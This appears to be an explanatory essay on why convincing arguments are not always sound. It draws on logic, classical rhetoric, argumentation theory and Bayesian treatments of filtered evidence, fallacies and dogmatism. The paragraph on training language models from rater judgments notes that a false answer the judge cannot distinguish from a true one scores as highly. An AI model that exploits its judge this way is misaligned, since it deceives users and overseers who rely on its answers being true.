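# The gap between what convinces and what is true

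## What separates a convincing argument from a sound one

An argument gives some claims, its premises, as reasons to accept another, its conclusion. Some arguments convince people without giving them good reasons, and others fail to convince despite giving good ones. Philosophers have disagreed since antiquity about how often this happens. Economists and psychologists later studied parts of the question with models and experiments, and AI researchers took it up once programs could write arguments fluent enough to persuade. The question matters to anyone who has to rely on arguments they cannot fully check, as people do for most of what they learn from doctors, courts and newspapers.

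### Four questions about one argument

"That's a good argument" can mean at least four things: that the conclusion is true, that the premises support the conclusion, that the argument convinces its audience, or that a particular listener is justified in being convinced, given what that listener knows and can check.

In logic, an argument is *valid* if its conclusion follows from its premises, meaning that the premises could not all be true while the conclusion was false. It is *sound* if it is valid and its premises are also true, so a sound argument always has a true conclusion. Validity alone rules out only the combination of true premises and a false conclusion, as the University of the West Indies' *Testing for Validity* points out, so a valid argument with a false premise can have either a true or a false conclusion.

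Outside mathematics, few people aim for validity. A doctor who reasons from symptoms to a disease, for example, hopes to show that the diagnosis is probable. *Argument strength* is how much the premises support the conclusion, so it covers these arguments as well as valid ones, which are the strongest. *Persuasiveness* is how far an argument moves an audience towards its conclusion, whether or not the conclusion is true. Persuasiveness depends on the audience, but strength doesn't, because it is a relation between statements.

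Many people find nothing wrong with the argument "All flowers have petals; all roses have petals; so all roses are flowers." Its conclusion is true, but the argument is invalid because the premises establish only that flowers and roses both have petals, which leaves open whether all roses are flowers. Kosourikhina and Handley (2025), in *Conflict detection with invalid inferences*, expose the fault in a version about needing water by replacing roses with humans: all flowers need water, humans need water, therefore humans are flowers. Stanovich (2012), in *The Fundamental Computational Biases of Human Cognition*, says that about 70% of university students get another variant wrong (living things need water, roses need water, so roses are living things).

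Psychologists use the term "belief bias" for this habit of judging an argument's logic by how believable its conclusion is. Macchi, Poli and colleagues (2019), in *How to Get Rid of the Belief Bias*, suggest a charitable explanation. In ordinary conversation, agreeing that roses are flowers is cooperative, since everybody knows it. On this view, part of the error is that participants answer whether the conclusion is true, when the experimenter meant to ask whether it follows from the premises.

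A valid argument can also fail to convince. "All mammals can walk; all whales are mammals; therefore all whales can walk" is valid but has a false premise and a false conclusion, and Macchi and colleagues note that most people do not accept it as valid.

Strong arguments can also lead to false conclusions even when every premise is true. In a fair lottery with a million tickets and one winner, a ticket-holder might read the rules, check that the draw is honest and conclude that her ticket will lose. Her premises make that conclusion 99.9999% probable. But all million holders can give the same argument, and the winner's conclusion will be false even though she reasoned as well as the others.

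Whether a listener is justified in accepting an argument is a separate question from whether the argument is sound or convincing. An accountant who accepts a bank statement after running every check her profession asks for is justified even if the statement turns out to be forged. A reader who accepts a two-hundred-page proof because the typesetting looks professional may have no good grounds for believing it, even if it is sound. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives "deceptively bad arguments" as one meaning of "fallacies". That definition needs both words because "bad" describes an argument's support and "deceptively" describes its effect on an audience.

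### Plato, the sophists and Aristotle

The classic complaint about persuasion is that it works without knowledge. In Plato's *Gorgias* (Lamb's translation of 1925), Socrates questions Gorgias, a celebrated teacher of rhetoric, the art of persuasive speech. Socrates gets him to agree that learning differs from believing, because a belief can be false but knowledge cannot. Some persuasion therefore produces knowledge and some produces only belief, and Gorgias concedes that rhetoric in the law courts produces only belief. Socrates adds that a speaker could not teach so many people such weighty matters in so short a time.

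In Plato's dialogue, Gorgias boasts that an orator would beat a doctor in a contest before an assembly, even for the post of physician. Socrates explicitly limits this claim to an ignorant audience, since the orator would have no such advantage among people who know medicine. It follows that a speaker who doesn't know the subject is more convincing than an expert to people who don't know it either. But Gorgias also says that he has often persuaded patients to take medicine or submit to surgery after their doctors had failed to persuade them, and in those cases his skill served the doctors' knowledge.

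Greeks usually counted Gorgias among the sophists, travelling teachers with a reputation for making the weaker argument the stronger. The phrase was associated above all with Protagoras. In Plato's *Apology*, Socrates lists the same accusation among the old slanders against himself, so it was plainly a stock charge and is poor evidence of what any one sophist taught. But it describes quite exactly the skill of making a case more persuasive without strengthening it.

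Aristotle, Plato's pupil, was more optimistic. In *Rhetoric*, he grants that a trained speaker can argue either side of a question, and he recommends the ability because it helps a person see the facts and answer unfair opponents. But he denies that both sides are equally easy to argue, holding that what is true and what is better are "practically always easier to prove and easier to believe in".

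Aristotle hedges this in several places. Even the most exact knowledge will not convince some audiences, because they cannot follow instruction, and a speaker has to start from what they already accept. Friendship, hatred and self-interest cloud juries' judgment. He also separates infallible signs, such as fever as a sign of illness, from fallible ones, such as fast breathing as a sign of fever, because a man can breathe hard without having one. So a listener may reach a false belief by ordinary reasoning from a true observation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Rhetoric* (2002) concludes that, on his account, even people who want only to establish the truth need rhetoric in front of a public audience.

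Aristotle says that if judges decide wrongly, the speakers on the right side have themselves to blame. This makes his claim hard to refute, because a defender can blame bad speaking whenever the truth loses.

### Hamblin's three standards

Modern philosophers took up the quarrel by asking what makes an argument good. The Australian philosopher Charles Hamblin set out three answers in *Fallacies* (1970), which teaching notes from McMaster University compare. The alethic standard, from the Greek word for truth, depends only on how things are. The epistemic standard depends on what people know, and the dialectical standard depends on what the parties to a discussion accept.

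| | Alethic | Epistemic | Dialectical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premises | true | known to be true | accepted |
| Step to the conclusion | follows reasonably directly | follows clearly | of an accepted kind |
| Conclusion, without the argument | no requirement | in doubt | not accepted |

An argument can be sound and still give nobody a reason to believe its conclusion, if nobody has any idea whether one of its premises is true. The conclusion must also be in doubt beforehand, which rules out begging the question, since an argument for something already beyond doubt serves no purpose. But requiring that the premises be known to be true is demanding. *Wittgenstein's Influence on Hamblin's Concept of Dialectical* (2010) quotes Hamblin's remark that "In practice, we often proceed on less than knowledge." He held that an argument from accepted premises by an accepted kind of step is good in a sense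 closer to the way people use logic.

The obvious objection to judging arguments by acceptance is that people accept many falsehoods, which would seem to make Gorgias right. *The Problem of Truth for Theories of Argument* (1998) warns of "an unhealthy relativism" and defends truth as a requirement on premises. In *Should We Assess the Basic Premises of an Argument*, Allen (1998) keeps both requirements and says that each captures a different sense of "good". That seems sensible, provided one says which sense is meant. Acceptance bears on whether an argument will convince, and truth on whether it is sound. Neither settles whether the listener is justified in believing the conclusion. Lumer offers a more direct test of this in *The Epistemic, Epistemological Theory of Argument*, where a good argument should normally produce a belief that is justified by the standards of the theory of knowledge.

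Hamblin distrusted truth as a working standard. "Truth and validity are onlookers' concepts," he wrote, in a passage reproduced in *Four Critical Essays on Argumentation*, and they presuppose a God's-eye view of the dispute, while the people arguing have only their own beliefs to go on. An experimenter who sets questions with known answers, however, does have an onlooker's view.

### Measuring the truth advantage

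That position makes Aristotle's claim testable. The *truth advantage* is how much more persuasive someone is when arguing for a true claim than for a false one, other things equal. Aristotle in effect holds that this advantage is positive on nearly every subject. The doctor example suggests that it shrinks, and may turn negative, as the audience knows less.

Counting who wins real disputes doesn't keep "other things equal", because speakers choose their sides. People who know a subject may prefer the true side, and rich clients can hire eloquent speakers to argue for a false one. So the experimenter picks questions with known answers and tosses a coin to decide whether each speaker argues for the true answer or a false one. Over many speakers and questions, skill, effort and topic balance out between the two groups. Aristotle could then no longer blame truth's losses on bad speakers, since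 they would argue for both sides equally often.

Suppose that judges who hear no argument choose the right one of two answers 60% of the time. A speech for the right answer raises its share from 60% to 80%, and a speech for the wrong answer raises its share from 40% to 45%. The raw difference in success is 35 points, but 20 of those points come from the judges' initial lean towards the truth. The truth advantage is the other 15 points, which is the difference between the 20 points gained by speakers for the truth and the 5 gained by speakers for the falsehood.

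Movement is the more useful measure for a listener. Let *p* be the share of judges who are right without any argument, *m*<sub>T</sub> the gain from a speech for the truth and *m*<sub>F</sub> the gain from a speech for the falsehood. If each judge hears one speaker, whose side a coin has decided, then

share of judges who end up right = *p* + (*m*<sub>T</sub> − *m*<sub>F</sub>) / 2.

In the example, that is 60 + 7.5, or 67.5%. If the two gains are equal, the speeches may change many minds without making the audience as a whole more accurate.

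The design has weaknesses. Human speakers who know they are defending a falsehood may argue half-heartedly, so the result would partly measure their discomfort. Assigning sides by coin toss also removes the speakers' choice of side, which is a large part of how persuasion works outside the laboratory. Researchers have recently run broadly similar experiments with AI systems as the speakers.

### Telling good from bad, and saying yes

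A listener can do well on true claims simply by believing everything. Psychologists therefore separate *discrimination*, the ability to tell good items from bad ones, from *response bias*, a general readiness to say yes (or no) whatever the item. Measuring either takes two numbers: the share of good items that people accept, *H*, and the share of bad items that they accept, *F*. A common method converts both shares into distances on a normal curve, written *z*, and computes

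discrimination: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

response bias: *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

A *d′* of zero means people accept good and bad items at the same rate. A negative *c* means they lean towards answering yes.

Testing how well people judge arguments requires measuring both how often they reject invalid ones and how often they accept valid ones. Macchi and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment in which long instructions explained validity and told participants to reject any conclusion they were not absolutely sure of. 83% of participants correctly rejected invalid arguments with believable conclusions, like the one about roses. But participants accepted only 75% of the valid arguments with believable conclusions, compared with 92% in an older study. Macchi and colleagues suspect that the instructions worked partly by making people more willing to reject any argument.

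A rough calculation separates changes in discrimination (*d′*) from changes in the tendency to say yes (*c*). *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* cites work by Evans and colleagues in which participants given ordinary instructions accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions 90% of the time. Together with the 92% for valid ones, that gives a *d′* of about 0.1 and a *c* of about −1.3, which means people said yes to nearly everything. With the strict instructions, *d′* is about 1.6 and *c* about 0.1. The figures come from different groups of people, so the exact values deserve little weight, but discrimination seems to have improved a great deal while the lean towards yes disappeared. Testing only invalid arguments could not have shown whether people had become better at telling valid from invalid or just more reluctant to accept any argument.

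The same distinction applies to the people who help train AI systems. Developers first train a *language model*, a computer program with a very large number of adjustable values, to predict what comes next in a huge body of text. The model then writes fluently, but its answers are not reliably helpful or truthful. Developers next train it on judgments of its answers. In the standard method, human raters pick the better of two answers to the same request. The developers fit a second program to predict these choices by scoring each answer, then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. Another language model can replace the raters, and for mathematics or computer code, an automatic check of the result can replace judgment altogether. Where the score does depend on judgment, training favours whatever the judge approves of, so a false answer that the judge cannot tell from a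 true one can score just as high.

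## How much a convincing argument should change your mind

If a listener cannot check a claim directly, whether the argument for it convinced her is still evidence, and she can work out how much that evidence should count. "Convinced" here means only that the argument seems right to her and that she can find no fault in it.

### Being convinced as a piece of evidence

Bayes' rule is the standard rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. It is simplest in odds, which compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false, so that a probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. The rule is

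odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. When the evidence is that an argument convinced the listener, the ratio is

P(convinces | true) / P(convinces | false)

where P means "the probability that" and the upright bar means "if the claim is".

Suppose an argument convinces a listener with probability 0.8 if its claim is true and 0.4 if it is false. Being convinced should then double her odds that the claim is true. If she gave the claim a 20% chance beforehand, her odds go from 1:4 to 2:4, a probability of 33%. Remaining unconvinced is evidence too. It has probability 0.2 if the claim is true and 0.6 if it is false, a ratio of one third, so she should drop from 20% to about 8%.

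She therefore still thinks the claim is probably false after hearing a convincing argument for it, since she began by thinking it unlikely and false claims convince her fairly often. If true and false claims were equally likely to come with arguments that convinced her, the ratio would be 1, and being convinced shouldn't change her mind at all, however compelling the argument felt. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander has argued that people are often in roughly this position on subjects they don't know.

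The ratio measures how far the evidence should move a belief, not where the belief ends up. The psychologists Hahn and Oaksford emphasize this difference in *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength* (2006) because it lets people with different starting points agree on how strong an argument is. The evidence that took our listener from 20% to 33% would take someone who began at 80% to 89%. They still disagree about the claim, but both can accept that the ratio is 2.

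### When the speaker tries several arguments

Now suppose that the speaker has *n* arguments for the claim, knows which of them would convince this listener, and shows her just one of those. She learns only that at least one of the *n* was convincing. If the claim is true, all *n* fail with probability 0.2<sup>*n*</sup>, and if it is false they all fail with probability 0.6<sup>*n*</sup>, provided that the arguments succeed or fail independently. The likelihood ratio becomes

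(1 − 0.2<sup>*n*</sup>) / (1 − 0.6<sup>*n*</sup>)

The table gives the results for a listener who starts at 20%. The last two columns cover the case where she learns that none of the *n* arguments convinces her.

| Arguments tried | Ratio if she sees one that convinces | Her belief then | Ratio if none convinces | Her belief then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 33% | 1/3 | 8% |
| 3 | 1.27 | 24% | 1/27 | 0.9% |
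| 5 | 1.08 | 21% | 1/243 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.01 | 20% | 1/59,049 | 0.0004% |

A listener who ignores the selection moves to 33% every time. One who knows the speaker had five arguments to choose from should move only to about 21%, even though the text is the same and she finds it just as convincing.

Being harder to fool helps less when the speaker has more arguments to choose from. If arguments for false claims convince a careful listener only 5% of the time, and arguments for true ones convince her 80% of the time, a single argument is 16 times as likely to convince her when its claim is true. That ratio falls to about 2.5 if the speaker had ten arguments to choose from, and to about 1.01 with a hundred.

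Usually she won't know how many arguments the speaker tried, so she should average each probability over the possible numbers before dividing. If one argument and five are equally likely in the original example, the ratio is 0.90/0.66, or about 1.36, which raises her probability from 20% to 25%.

A long search for a good argument for a claim is far more informative if it finds nothing than if it finds one. If the claim were true, five attempts would almost certainly have produced something convincing. But a listener has to hear about the failures, and a speaker who wants the claim believed has no reason to report them. This kind of evidence therefore comes mostly from searches that the listener makes herself or that a candid person makes for her.

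All the figures for more than one argument assume that the arguments are independent. If the five arguments are rewordings that succeed or fail together, the speaker has only one argument, so the ratio for a convincing argument stays at 2 and five failures count as one, which gives 8% rather than 0.1%. Real failures often share a cause, such as a searcher who doesn't know the subject, so nobody should take the 0.1% literally.

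Selection ruins the evidence when each extra argument gives a false claim another chance to convince, but dependence between arguments can even reverse this effect. Suppose that arguments for a true claim still succeed or fail separately, but that arguments for a false one all share a flaw, which the listener either sees every time or never sees. With five arguments, the ratio is then about 1/0.4, or 2.5, so the selected argument is better evidence than a single unselected one. If only the arguments for the true claim succeed or fail together, the ratio is 0.8/0.92, and a convincing argument should slightly lower the listener's belief.

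### Filtered evidence

*Filtered evidence* is evidence chosen by someone who wants a particular conclusion believed. It can be entirely true. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007), the AI researcher and essayist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a clever arguer hired to sell a box that may contain a diamond. The arguer may not lie, but he may leave things out. He points out that the box has a blue stamp, and that boxes with diamonds have blue stamps more often than empty ones do. This is real evidence, but if he has enough such signs to choose from, it seems he could make the buyer believe anything.

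Yudkowsky answers that the buyer should reason from the fact that the speaker chose to mention the blue stamp, given how he selects his statements, rather than from the stamp alone. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* illustrates this with a coin that is equally likely to be biased towards heads, landing heads two thirds of the time, or towards tails, landing heads one third of the time. Somebody flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. Yudkowsky then asks how likely the coin is to favour heads.

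The answer depends on how the speaker chose which flips to report. If he picked those three flips before tossing the coin, each head doubles the odds and the answer is 89%. If he looked through the results for any three heads, and would have said nothing if there were fewer, it is about 59%. If he always reports every head, the other seven flips were tails and the answer is about 6%.

The Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about a game show, has the same structure. A contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a prize, and the host opens another door to show an empty room. She should switch to the remaining door if he always opens an empty door that she didn't pick, but stay if he opens one only when her first choice was right, even though she sees the same thing in both cases.

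In the discussion under the essay, Yudkowsky tracks the buyer's belief as the arguer talks. It starts at 50% and rises with each point, because each new point rules out the possibility that he had already run out. It drops sharply when he says "therefore", because she then knows he has no more points. Another commenter adds that poor arguments are informative before the end, because people usually put their better ones first. *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away* describes a statistical version in which each argument is a random draw from a bell curve. If the listener allows for draws the speaker has held back, a weak argument for a belief can rationally move her away from it.

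A clever arguer who expects her to reason like this will keep talking, and economists have modeled speakers and listeners who anticipate each other this way.

Yudkowsky warns against dismissing any unwelcome argument on the ground that somebody selected it. A person who already knows a dispute well has probably heard her own side's best points, so she loses nothing when an opponent leaves them out, and the evidence he does present still counts. Selected evidence is most likely to mislead someone who is hearing about a subject for the first time and from one side only. Courts deal with this by having two opposed advocates, so that somebody has a motive to present each piece of evidence. Yudkowsky thinks this works almost as well as a single curious inquirer when there are two possible answers, but less well when there are many.

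He also says that nobody can really trust the theory of natural selection until they have listened to creationists for five minutes. In terms of the table, this treats the creationists' efforts as a long search that found nothing convincing. One commenter objected that poor opposing arguments don't confirm a theory, which should be judged by its predictions. The objection is fair if the listener has no idea how good the search was. But creationists have had a long time and a strong motive to find a good argument, so their failure is some evidence for natural selection.

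### Why long arguments feel stronger than they are

People can overrate a long argument even when the person making it hides nothing. If an argument has twenty independent steps, each 95% likely to be right, the probability that all twenty are right is 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 36%. People probably miss this because they check one step at a time. They treat each likely step as certain, and after accepting all twenty they are inclined to accept the whole argument.

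The 36% is the probability that the argument holds, and its conclusion may be true even if it doesn't. If the conclusion is still 20% likely when the argument fails, its overall probability is 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.2, or about 49%. The 36% also assumes that the steps fail independently. If they all fail in the same circumstances, the whole argument is 95% likely to hold. In the worst case, no two steps ever fail together, and the twenty 5% chances of failure add up to 100%, so the argument is certain to fail.

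Length has the opposite effect when the parts are separate reasons for the same conclusion. Twenty independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of only 1.2, have a combined ratio of about 38, which raises the probability of a claim from 20% to 91%. A reader can tell the two kinds of argument apart by imagining one part removed. The conclusion no longer follows if the argument is a chain, but it loses only a little support if the parts are separate reasons.

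Some theorists of argument reject the multiplication and follow Theophrastus' rule, under which a chain of deductive steps supports its conclusion no less than its weakest step does. For the twenty steps, that would mean 95%. Hahn and Oaksford reply with an example from physics. Scientists believe in electrons partly because they see tracks in a cloud chamber, a device that makes the paths of particles visible, and take those tracks to be signs of electrons. The premise that the tracks are signs of electrons can be true only if electrons exist, so it can never be more probable than the conclusion that they do. Hahn and Oaksford argue that Theophrastus' rule therefore has the absurd consequence that no observation in the chamber could raise anyone's belief in electrons.

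### Fallacies as weak evidence

The same ratio can explain why everyday arguments are strong or weak. In *The rationality of informal argumentation*, Hahn and Oaksford (2007) apply it to the textbook fallacies. They argue that many so-called fallacies are forms of argument whose strength depends on their content, so a textbook example may be very weak evidence without being a mistake in reasoning. Korb (2003), in *Bayesian Informal Logic and Fallacy*, independently argued that some of them are wholly or partly justified on Bayesian grounds.

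"Ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't" is an argument from ignorance. It has the same form as "This drug is safe, because no trial has found side effects", which doctors routinely rely on. *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance* (Oaksford and Hahn, 2004) describes the textbook examples as "not unsound but simply weak". The ghost argument is weak because we have no good test for ghosts and most people think them very unlikely to begin with.

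To illustrate the drug argument with invented numbers, suppose a trial finds a toxic effect in 70% of toxic drugs and, by mistake, in 5% of harmless ones. A toxic result then favours the claim that the drug is toxic by 0.70/0.05, or 14. A clean result favours the claim that it is harmless by 0.95/0.30, or about 3.2. The argument from ignorance, which relies on the clean result, is therefore weaker, but ten clean trials with independent errors would have a combined ratio of about 100,000. As Hahn (2020) points out in *Argument Quality in Real World Argumentation*, if nobody has run a trial, "no side effects have been found" is equally probable whether the drug is toxic or harmless, so the ratio is 1. The long search for a convincing argument in the table is a strong argument from ignorance.

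An appeal to an expert's authority is good evidence if experts say such things much more often when they are true, but a powerful person may be equally likely to say something whether or not it is true. Slippery-slope arguments oppose a step because of where it might lead, so evaluating them also requires judging how bad the outcome would be. Hahn and Oaksford compare the warning that legalizing cannabis will increase heroin use with the warning that it will increase listening to reggae. Even if both outcomes were equally likely, only the heroin warning would give most people a reason to object.

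The Bayesian account of circular arguments is perhaps the neatest. "God exists, because God exists" is valid, and sound if God exists, but useless for persuading anyone. Logic alone has trouble explaining why. On the Bayesian account, the premise cannot change the probability of the conclusion because they are the same statement.

People's intuitions follow the theory at least roughly. *Rational argument, rational inference* describes an experiment in which 73 participants rated arguments like the ones about drugs. They found positive arguments stronger than arguments from ignorance, gave more weight to reliable sources, and were more convinced when they already leaned towards the claim. Bayes' rule predicts the direction of all three results. But the results don't show that people give evidence the right weight, since someone can rank two arguments correctly while badly overrating both.

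### Strength, truth and probabilities nobody knows

Hahn later argued that argument strength "must have some meaningful connection with truth" if arguments are to lead people to the truth. She rejected the common practice in persuasion research of calling an argument strong because a test group found it strong, since the group's judgment shows only how persuasive the argument was.

Hahn's own standard also has a difficulty, because its probabilities are degrees of belief. An argument's strength therefore depends partly on the person judging it, whereas the earlier definition made strength a relation between statements. Hahn concedes that probability theory, like logic, cannot establish whether an argument's premises are true. It directly requires only that a person's beliefs be consistent with one another.

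She answers that beliefs which fit together are also more accurate in a definite sense. Suppose someone gives both a claim and its denial a 60% chance, and we score each belief by the square of its distance from the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0. The total error is 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52, whichever of the two is true. If they had given each 50%, it would have been 0.50, so they could have done better without learning anything about the world. But the buyer who takes the clever arguer's facts at face value may have beliefs that fit together perfectly and still be wrong about the diamond, because she has the wrong probabilities for what the arguer would say.

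The most common objection to this approach is that listeners rarely know the probabilities it needs. Hahn and Oaksford attribute versions of this objection to the philosophers Douglas Walton and Robert Ennis, and reply that rough numbers are often enough. A listener can use five broad grades from "very unlikely" to "almost certain", or try a range of values and see whether the answer changes much. In the running example, if false claims convince her between 30% and 60% of the time, a single unselected argument should raise her confidence from 20% to between 25% and 40%. That range is wide, but even at 40% the claim is more likely false than true, so she shouldn't believe it yet.

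The reply is less comforting when somebody has selected the argument, because a listener may have a fair idea of how often an expert is right but no idea how many arguments a salesman discarded. For the careful listener, the ratio falls from 16 with one attempt to almost exactly 1 with a hundred. The economist Robin Hanson, commenting on Yudkowsky's essay, said that we really want to know which filters doctors, lawyers, parents and teachers typically apply.

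The other unknown is how often false claims convince her. Her own experience is a poor guide, because if an argument fooled her and she never found out, she remembers it as correct. Studies can avoid this problem by using questions with known answers. Marcoci, Webb and colleagues (2023), in *Validating a forced-choice method for eliciting quality-of-reasoning judgments*, quote Hahn's claim about strength and truth but add the proviso "at least when we have all the relevant evidence". Their untrained raters compared pairs of arguments from teams that were trying to solve the problems, and preferred the argument for the more accurate answer 62% of the time, or odds of about 1.6 to 1.

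## Whether to accept an argument you cannot refute

Let *a* and *b* be equal numbers other than zero.

1. *a* = *b*
2. *a*² = *ab* (multiply both sides by *a*)
3. *a*² − *b*² = *ab* − *b*² (subtract *b*²)
4. (*a* + *b*)(*a* − *b*) = *b*(*a* − *b*) (factorize)
5. *a* + *b* = *b* (divide both sides by *a* − *b*)
6. 2*b* = *b*, so 2 = 1

A reader who has forgotten most of her algebra may find nothing wrong with any line, but she is still right to reject the conclusion. She can be sure there is a fault without knowing that it is in line 5, which divides by zero because *a* and *b* are equal. Philosophers disagree about how often people can reject an argument in this way when the conclusion is less obviously false.

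### Weighing the premises against the conclusion

Since a valid argument can't have true premises and a false conclusion,

P(all the premises are true) ≤ P(the conclusion is true)

Someone who gives the conclusion a 1% chance therefore can't consistently give more than a 1% chance to all the premises being true, counting the rule behind each step as a premise. Her doubts about the separate premises must add up to at least 99%, so if there are five, she must give at least one of them no more than about 80%. But she can give all five about 80%, so she can consistently find each premise fairly likely and still reject the conclusion.

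The English philosopher G. E. Moore answered sceptics who argue that nobody can know there is a world outside their own mind by saying that "here is a hand" is more certain than any premise they could use. According to Jeremy Fantl, in *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018), Moore suspected one of Bertrand Russell's premises, that a belief based on induction or analogy is never certain knowledge. But Moore was only "inclined to think" it false and didn't much care where the argument went wrong.

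But accepting the premises and becoming confident of the conclusion would be just as consistent. Someone who is 99% sure that the Earth is flat can use Moore's reply against a sound argument that it is round. The reply is therefore only as good as the grounds for rejecting the conclusion. Those grounds are excellent for 1 = 2, since anyone can put one apple next to another and count. The inequality also applies only to valid arguments. For other arguments, the likelihood ratio determines how much a listener's confidence in the conclusion should change.

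### When failing to find a flaw means little

Alexander (2019), in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, describes reading Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, a work of pseudohistory, and finding it obviously correct. He then found the rebuttals devastating, until the replies to them made him feel silly for having doubted Velikovsky. He stopped going back and forth after reading other fringe authors, who all seemed to have almost proved their theories, even though the theories conflicted. One traced the story of Noah's Flood to the fall of Atlantis, another to a change in the Earth's orbit, and another to giant waves from a meteor strike. Alexander concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and accepted what professors of archaeology believe.

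His method gives readers some idea of how often false arguments convince them. If five incompatible theories about the Bronze Age all convince a reader, at least four of them must be false, and the reader can work this out without knowing anything about the period.

If false arguments convince a listener as often as true ones, the ratio is 1 and the listener should keep his prior, the probability he gave the claim before hearing the argument. Alexander recommends this, but he also says he would refuse to admit "even the slightest possibility" that the other person might be right. That goes too far, because with a ratio of 1, a claim that had a 3% chance should stay at 3%, not fall to zero. He limits the policy to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. He would have most people apply it much more widely, saying that taking ideas seriously is the wrong strategy for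 99% of people 99% of the time, but he gives no evidence for those figures.

Fantl argues that a person can know a claim even after spending a long time on a counterargument, finding every step compelling and failing to find a flaw. He calls such counterarguments "apparently flawless". For example, a murderer who learns that somebody else's fingerprints are on the weapon may have no idea how they got there, but he still knows that he committed the murder.

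The murderer has evidence that other people lack, but Fantl extends the point to controversies where both sides could share all their evidence. Clever people want to find arguments against any controversial claim, and many of their arguments use methods that a layperson can't judge. She should therefore expect some of them to seem flawless even if her belief is true. Fantl follows the philosopher Thomas Kelly in regarding this attitude as a kind of modesty, because the layperson blames her own limits for her failure to find the flaw.

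To put invented numbers on this, suppose an expert and a novice are both 95% sure that the conclusion of a statistical argument for telepathy is false. Bad arguments of this kind seem flawless to the expert 10% of the time and to the novice 80% of the time, while good ones seem flawless to both 80% of the time. If neither finds a flaw, the expert's confidence should fall to about 70%, but the novice's should stay at 95%.

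A novice in statistics is entitled to keep her belief when she can't refute an argument against it, even if an expert in her place would have to revise it. One critic has suggested that she should therefore revise hers at least a little, but an expert's failure to find a flaw is informative in a way that hers isn't. She should find out, if she can, whether experts have found a flaw. If they have looked and can't find one either, that is evidence she can use.

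Her reasons for her own belief may be no better. If her case against telepathy is also statistical, she should distrust it as much as the case for telepathy. Fantl accepts this and says she keeps her knowledge only if it rests on kinds of evidence she can assess. He also notes that finding an apparent flaw in an argument may be little reason to reject it, because people tend to see flaws even in sound arguments for things they disbelieve.

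Fantl allows that we can sometimes know a claim is true just because it is obvious. This is the weakest part of his case, because a sense of what is obvious is only as reliable as the experience it comes from, and most people have no representative experience of research on telepathy.

Ignoring arguments one hasn't read raises a similar problem. Nathan Ballantyne, whose example Fantl discusses, imagines someone who studied an economic question carefully fifteen years ago and now discovers hundreds of articles on it that she hasn't read. Ballantyne thinks her old belief is usually no longer rational. Fantl is more optimistic, and points out that people who have never read Holocaust denial literature still know that the Holocaust happened. Both seem right about their own examples. The person in Ballantyne's example has no reason to expect the new articles to be worse than the ones she read,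 while the evidence for the Holocaust is overwhelming and deniers have had decades to answer it.

### Deciding in advance to ignore evidence

The American philosopher Saul Kripke found an argument that seems to justify ignoring all future evidence against anything one knows. He presented it in a lecture in 1972 and published it in 2011. *Kripke and the dogmatism paradox* (2016) reproduces its steps, which are roughly as follows.

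Suppose a woman knows that Tom stole a book. If he did, any evidence that he didn't is misleading, because it points to a false conclusion. She can work this out, so she knows that any such evidence is misleading. If she let it change her mind, she would lose a true belief, which she wants to avoid. So she should resolve now not to let any future evidence change her mind.

The philosopher Gilbert Harman, who used the example of Tom, replied in 1973 that new evidence can change what a person knows. If a witness gives Tom an alibi, the woman may no longer know that he stole the book, and then she no longer knows that the alibi is misleading. Kripke answered that he meant a resolution made in advance, while she still knows that Tom stole the book. That seems a fair answer, because Harman explains why she shouldn't ignore the alibi when it arrives but not why she shouldn't resolve beforehand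 to ignore it.

A resolution to ignore evidence against what a person knows looks harmless only if she treats what she knows as certain. Suppose that she can know something without being completely certain of it, and that she is 95% sure Tom is guilty. A witness would give him an alibi 90% of the time if he were innocent and 2% of the time if he were guilty. She has only about a 6% chance of hearing an alibi, but if she hears one, the probability that Tom is guilty falls to about 30%. A resolution to ignore alibis makes a difference only in those cases, and in about 70% of them it would leave her believing something false.

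*Kripke and the dogmatism paradox* instead defends the conclusion that someone who knows a claim should ignore evidence against it, if all she wants is to keep her true belief. She should do so in the same sense that a gravely ill woman should drink from a cup that happens to contain the cure, even if she has no idea what is in it. This position is coherent, but it gives the believer little help in deciding what to do, since she also has false beliefs that seem to her just like knowledge.

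Kripke granted that the dogmatic strategy is sometimes rational. It is plausibly rational for someone who expects to judge badly later. For example, someone about to sit through a sales presentation for a holiday flat might decide beforehand to sign nothing that day. If these presentations are equally convincing for good and bad flats, she gives up no useful evidence. Fantl thinks his view is compatible with Harman's reply, because unexpected evidence can destroy knowledge, while a counterargument that a person should have expected often won't.

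### Examining unwelcome arguments more closely

People often examine unwelcome arguments harder than welcome ones. In two experiments on affirmative action and gun control, Taber and Lodge (2006) found that participants disputed the arguments they disagreed with and accepted the others uncritically. Their attitudes became stronger as a result. But reading both sides may not usually have this effect, since *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* reports that mixed evidence infrequently moved people from a moderate position to a more extreme one.

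Kelly, in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008), considers two people who disagree about whether capital punishment deters murder and who both become more confident after seeing the same mixed evidence. *Virtuous and Vicious Selective Scrutiny* (2021) describes him as defending this result as rational when it comes from closer scrutiny, which it contrasts with "Kripkean dogmatism", or dismissing contrary evidence by reflex. The contrast matters because a person who looks for faults may find real ones, and it would be strange to tell her to forget them.

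She can still go wrong. Suppose that four studies find that capital punishment deters murder and four find that it doesn't. Half of all such studies have a serious flaw that makes their results no better than a coin toss, and the other half are right two times in three. She starts out 60% confident that capital punishment deters murder, examines only the four studies that disagree with her, and correctly finds that two are flawed. That seems to leave four good studies against two, which would raise her confidence to 86%.

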